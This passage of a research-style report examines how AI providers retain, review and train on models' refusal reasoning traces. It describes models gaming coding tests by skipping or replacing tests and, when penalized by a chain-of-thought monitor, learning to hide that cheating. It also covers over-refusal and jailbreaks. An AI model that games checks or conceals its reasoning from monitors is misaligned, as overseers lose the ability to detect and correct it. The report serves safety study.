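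The provider could keep a list of deleted record numbers and remove those records from every restored backup before anyone uses it, so that deleted traces don't return to the live system. It could instead encrypt each day's traces under a separate key and destroy the key on day 14, which would make the copies in the backups unreadable too. That works only if the provider doesn't back up the keys alongside the traces.

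The main schedule also doesn't cover the lines that reviewers paste into case files and emails. The provider can reduce this copying by having case files link to the trace, with the link expiring when the trace does. Blocking copying and downloads helps too, though a reviewer can still photograph a screen. Some reviewers work for outside companies. OpenAI says outside review platforms receive only flagged content and keep samples for "the period of review", but it doesn't give that period in days.

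An innocent person's trace is most likely to be kept for years because of a false flag. Under the sample schedule, the two-year period starts only after a reviewer confirms misuse, which would remove most of the classifier's 499 daily false alarms. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 2% of those false alarms, there would be about 10 a day, or 7,300 innocent people's files after two years. The provider could have a second reviewer read each confirmed case without seeing the first decision. At 90 cases a day, that would take about seven and a half hours and require one more full-time reviewer.

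A nightly count finds only the copies the provider knows about. To look for others, the provider could create a fake refusal containing a unique phrase each week and send it through the whole process, including review. Once the longest applicable retention period has passed, it could search the logs, restored backups, case files and research folders for the phrase. This test would reveal a forgotten database, but it would miss photographs, emails on private accounts and developers' encrypted blocks.

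## Using the traces as training data

Under the sample schedule, the provider's researchers keep a random 1% of refusal traces for 90 days. If they train a model on those traces, the training can affect the model's behavior long after the copies expire.

A provider can use traces to teach a safety classifier to recognize dangerous reasoning, to teach a model to imitate good refusals, or to reward and penalize a model for what it writes in its own reasoning. Training a classifier mainly raises privacy problems, because it leaves the main model unchanged. Imitation can pass on the weaknesses of whichever model wrote the examples. Rewards and penalties carry the largest risk, since they can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good while it continues to misbehave.

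### Training a safety classifier

*HarmThoughts* finds that harmful reasoning often builds up in stages. Given a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), a model may drop an initial refusal, find reasons to help and split the task into steps before it writes anything openly harmful. A classifier trained to recognize these stages could stop a response earlier than one trained only on answers. A provider's own traces would be good training data, because a classifier trained on one set of prompts can fail badly on another, as one of the Gemma probes did.

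Of the invented provider's 579 daily flags, 499 are false alarms. If the provider trained a new classifier using unchecked flags as labels, 86% of its "harmful" examples would be harmless, and the new classifier would repeat the old one's mistakes. Reviewers' decisions make much better labels. Under the sample schedule, the provider deletes cleared cases within 14 days, so it would have to copy some into the training set before then, with the names replaced.

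The main model stays unchanged only if the provider keeps the classifier's scores out of that model's training.

### How deliberative alignment works

The best-known way of teaching a model to imitate good refusals is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for o1 and its successors. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to work out the rules from the labels. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the model learns the text of the rules and how to reason about them:

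1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a request along with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes reasoning that cites those rules, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI drops the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the instructions but keeps the request, the reasoning and the answer.
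5. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, which means training the model to reproduce them. The instructions no longer contain the rules, so the model has to learn them.
6. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards good answers to further requests. OpenAI hid the reasoning from the scoring model at this stage, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, a user wants an untraceable way to pay for an adult website so the police can't find them. The user writes the question in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the question, suspects a trick, matches the request to a rule about helping people break the law and decides to refuse. The published excerpt includes the user's intent and the rule, but no advice on hiding payments.

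OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at avoiding harmful answers, and also more willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. All four models are long out of date.

Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called the method good work for everyday safety but pointed out that the jailbreaks used to test it were designed for models that don't reason about rules. He also argued that it helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes but would only make a model with bad goals better at pursuing them.

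Later tests on open models showed that a model's original behavior can survive this training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning from seven others. A larger or more capable teacher didn't always produce a safer student, and a weak one could also reduce the student's general ability. When a 14-billion-parameter model learned from one with 1.5 billion, its scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%.

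The students were also inconsistent. Often, when a student's single response to a harmful request was unsafe, more than half of eight further attempts were safe. The unsafe responses were closer to what the student would have written before its safety training. Picking the attempt whose internal state least resembled the original model's cut attackers' success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. But this requires generating eight responses to every request, and it lowered scores on two general tests by about 8% and 11%.

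### Where the examples come from

Most of the methods that followed differ in who writes the reasoning and how much of it the model copies. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) surveys several of them. DirectRefusal trains a model on short standard refusals, which restores refusing but can badly hurt the model's reasoning. SafeChain trains the model on long safety traces from a stronger model, SAFEPATH teaches it only a short safety-minded opening, and STAR-1 uses a small, heavily filtered set of examples. In ThinkSafe, the model writes its own examples. The researchers instruct it to refuse, filter the traces with a safety classifier and fine-tune the model on the traces that pass.

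None of this requires keeping traces from customers' refused requests. OpenAI generated its examples from its rules and a set of labeled prompts, and ThinkSafe produces new refusals on demand. A provider can usually generate good refusal reasoning, so training a model to imitate users' traces is a weak reason to keep them. Real traces are more useful for finding which kinds of request the model gets wrong, and the provider can then write new prompts of those kinds.

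### Rewarding safe reasoning

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model also needs rewards for its reasoning. Their method, SARA, scores each response to a harmful prompt like this:

reward = ½ × (safety of the trace × earliness) + ½ × safety of the answer

Every score runs from 0 to 1. Earliness depends on how soon the model recognizes the harm and turns away from it. If four of a trace's 20 sentences come before that point, earliness is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. If that trace scores 0.9 for safety and the answer scores 1, the reward is 0.86. A model that refuses without recognizing the harm in its reasoning gets at most 0.5. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on not refusing.

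The researchers trained two models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to cause refusals. They compared SARA with three imitation methods and RECAP, which rewards only safe answers. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 model. The first two columns of results come from ordinary harmful prompts, and the last is a helpfulness score on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

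| Method | Traces that recognize the harm (%) | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6 | 79.8 | 67.6 |
| STAR-1 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| SafeChain | 49.6 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| SAFEPATH | 49.4 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| RECAP | 71.0 | 98.8 | 67.0 |
| SARA | 72.8 | 95.4 | 91.2 |

Imitation barely changed how often this model's answers were safe. On the other model, which has 14 billion parameters, SafeChain raised safe answers from 64.0% to 82.2%, but helpfulness fell from 97.8 to 69.3, so the model also mistakenly refused many more requests.

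On the larger model, RECAP did slightly better than SARA, with 96.6% safe answers and a helpfulness score of 99.6, compared with 95.0% and 96.8 for SARA. That model could answer safely and avoid mistaken refusals without being rewarded for its reasoning. SARA's advantage was that the model recognized the harm in more of its traces, 80.4% compared with 75.8% for RECAP.

Even that advantage is hard to interpret, because the same automated judge rewarded the safety-aware sentences during training and counted them afterwards. The model may have learned to write such a sentence early without changing how it reasons. The main tests cover safety, helpfulness and general ability, but not whether a monitor could still tell from the trace what the model was doing.

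Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded a model for harmful reasoning. They suspect that models refuse harmless requests partly because the models never work out what an ambiguous request might mean. Before the training, they gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it turned harmful, the answer usually became less safe too.

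Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, gets a capped reward for exploring harmful reasoning and another reward for a safe answer. In an example about blackmail, it starts working through the steps, then stops and refuses. When the researchers applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved this. SEAR had the best balance between safety and mistaken refusals among the open models of its size they tested, and it was harder to attack by writing the start of its reasoning for it.

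A provider that trained its model this way might wrongly refuse fewer chemists, but the stored traces of its remaining refusals would probably contain more dangerous detail. It would need tighter access controls and faster deletion than a provider using SARA.

### What happened when OpenAI penalized bad thoughts

The main evidence against penalizing a model for its reasoning comes from coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes an experiment in which models had to repair small pieces of software and earned a reward when the code passed a set of tests.

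The researchers first used GPT-4o to monitor a training run of OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The model being trained found two cheats that worked almost everywhere, ending the program before all the tests had run and skipping the tests. A monitor given the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of these cheats, compared with 60% for a monitor given only the actions and final output.

They then used a less advanced model to test what happens when the monitor's verdict affects the reward. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to do so, which made cheating easy to measure. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once the researchers undid the edits. One copy of the model only had to pass the tests, while the other also had to avoid setting off a GPT-4o monitor that read only its reasoning.

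At first, the penalized copy produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary copy and cheated no more often. With further training, it still cheated at a significant rate, although less often than the ordinary copy, and it had learned to hide the cheating. The monitor caught nearly all of the ordinary copy's cheating but almost none of the penalized copy's.

In one of the ordinary copy's traces, the model planned to skip all the tests and then did. In one of the penalized copy's traces, the model discussed how a counter in the code should work, then replaced a test with a line that does nothing. A model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

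To apply a light penalty and stop before the model starts hiding its reasoning, a company would need a way to detect this change. The researchers could detect it only because they had a separate measure of cheating, and a comparable measure is rarely available for refusals. If a provider penalized a model for writing that a request looked like a safety test, such remarks would disappear from the traces, and the provider might not know whether the model had stopped identifying requests as tests.

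Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the cheats were simple and that a monitor would have caught them if it had also read the actions. More complicated misbehavior may also be harder to carry out without writing down a plan. But a refusal usually leaves no actions to check, so a provider's situation would be fairly close to having a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises developers against strong direct pressure on reasoning and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure. Baker and colleagues list several weaker, indirect pressures that could have similar effects, including penalizing the model for long traces, fixing only the problems that a monitor finds, and fine-tuning on polished reasoning, as in deliberative alignment. Training answers to follow the rules could also affect the reasoning, because the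 same model writes both.

Other experiments partly support this worry. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tested models on mathematics and formal proofs. Monitors became much less accurate even when the reward depended only on the task, and less accurate still when it also depended on the monitor. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) found that preference training, which rewards responses that a scoring model rates highly, can make a model's explanations less faithful to how it reached its answers. So leaving the traces out of the reward reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

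### Grading by accident

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had exposed some models' reasoning to the systems that scored them, without meaning to.

| Company | Models | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 to 5.4 mini | 1.5% of responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |
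| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, through a separate, earlier error | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end |
| Anthropic | Opus 4 | No figure |

OpenAI published its account on May 7. The list of its models comes from *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on the community site Skool. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect this kind of grading and ran it on past training. Redwood had seen an early draft of OpenAI's account and persuaded the company to add missing information.

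OpenAI looked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability score, from the evaluations OpenAI introduced in December 2025, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. It ran further experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, all but one with more affected samples than any of the released models had.

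Redwood mostly agrees that the damage was probably small, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is rare effects. For example, if 1.5% of responses were graded and a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, losing reward each time, it would be penalized in 15 of every million responses. The model might then learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning while its overall monitorability score barely changed. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed such remarks at roughly 3%. Outsiders can't narrow this estimate much because the total amount of training is a commercial secret.

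Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview attributes the 8% to a technical error that gave reward code access to the reasoning. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

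According to a footnote in the report, Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the oldest were trained with incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a recent Claude model's refusal traces look clean, it may partly have inherited that habit from models that Anthropic trained to produce clean-looking traces.

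Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that a couple of person-weeks of work would have produced a fairly reliable check. Developers could alter only the reasoning in a sample of responses and see whether the reward changes, or they could read what the reward code receives. With 8% of episodes affected, 100 random samples would include at least one bad case more than 99.9% of the time. That chance falls to about 78% with 1.5% affected and about 1% with 0.01% affected, so rare errors need automated checks.

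In the same article, written before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood said OpenAI had apparently avoided the problem. A provider that hasn't searched its past training shouldn't assume it has avoided the problem. Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable search.

### Whether to clean the traces

A provider that doesn't train its model's reasoning keeps the best evidence of why the model refused, along with any dangerous details in the traces. Training the model to leave those details out makes the traces safer to show and less harmful if leaked, but may also make them less truthful. Baker and colleagues warn that if a company trained a model not to write out dangerous details before refusing, the model could also learn to hide harmful intentions.

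For a company that runs its own model, the simplest option is to clean the summary and leave the raw trace alone, since correcting the summarizer needn't affect how the main model reasons. But if users choose between responses partly because of the summaries, and the company trains on those choices, the training will still influence the main model's reasoning. The company could avoid that by hiding the summaries from people who rate responses, though it would still have to protect the raw trace.

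A monitor can also block bad responses without taking part in training. Baker and colleagues discarded any solution that the monitor flagged and let the model try again, up to 32 times. Few of the solutions accepted from the ordinary copy were cheats. With the penalized copy, accepted cheating rose quickly about a quarter of the way through training. By midway through training, however, the ordinary copy often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

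Traces can also guide training indirectly. Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its monitors, and that when one finds a problem, it looks for the cause and writes new training data that doesn't resemble the original case. It used this approach when a model refused too many requests about AI safety research. An imbalance in the safety data had made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style, and Anthropic corrected it without training on any safety research requests. A provider could investigate its mistaken refusals in the same way, using the random sample of traces to find the cause and keeping those traces out of the new training data.

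Researchers are also looking for rewards that do less harm. The information theory experiments tested a reward designed to keep the reasoning informative about the answer. This preserved monitorability and prevented the model from cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest scoring only part of each trace. Neither idea has enough evidence yet for a provider to rely on it.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning is necessary for reliable safety. Their case is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can read the raw traces rather than a company's summary of them. Someone releasing such a model might reasonably accept less informative traces in exchange for fewer dangerous ones. The provider of a hosted model can restrict access to the traces, so it gains much less from supervising them.

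### Training on chats after a user opts out

Anthropic can train on some flagged chats even if the user has turned training off. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the policy that took effect on September 25, 2025. Before then, Anthropic generally needed consumers' permission to train on their chats. Now it can use them unless the user opts out, and opting out doesn't cover chats that the user reports or chats flagged for safety review.

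ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes the clause that lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". ConductAtlas objects that the opt-out is less useful because Anthropic alone decides what to flag.

The safety exception is older than the 2025 change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train its safety classifiers and "internal generative models" on flagged content after separating it from the user's ID. Anthropic could link the content to the ID again to enforce its rules. Removing the ID also doesn't make a trace anonymous if the reasoning contains the user's name.

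The clauses in both versions refer to "Inputs and Outputs" and don't mention reasoning, so it is unclear whether Anthropic can train on the raw trace behind a flagged refusal. The consumer policy doesn't cover data that Anthropic processes on behalf of business customers.

What OpenAI and Google can do is less clear. Both let reviewers read some chats, but that doesn't mean they can train on them. Google's consumer terms mention the model's reasoning, while OpenAI's don't. Neither company's retention terms make clear whether it can train a safety classifier on flagged chats from people who opted out, or whether the training data could include the traces.

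There is a reasonable case for an exception to the opt-out, because safety classifiers would have few real examples to learn from if everyone who misused a model could opt out. But if 30% of the invented provider's users opted out, an exception for every flagged request would cover about 174 of their refusals a day, 150 of them false alarms. Limiting the exception to misuse confirmed by a reviewer would reduce the total to about 24, plus a few reviewer errors. The provider could take its harmless examples from users who had agreed to training.
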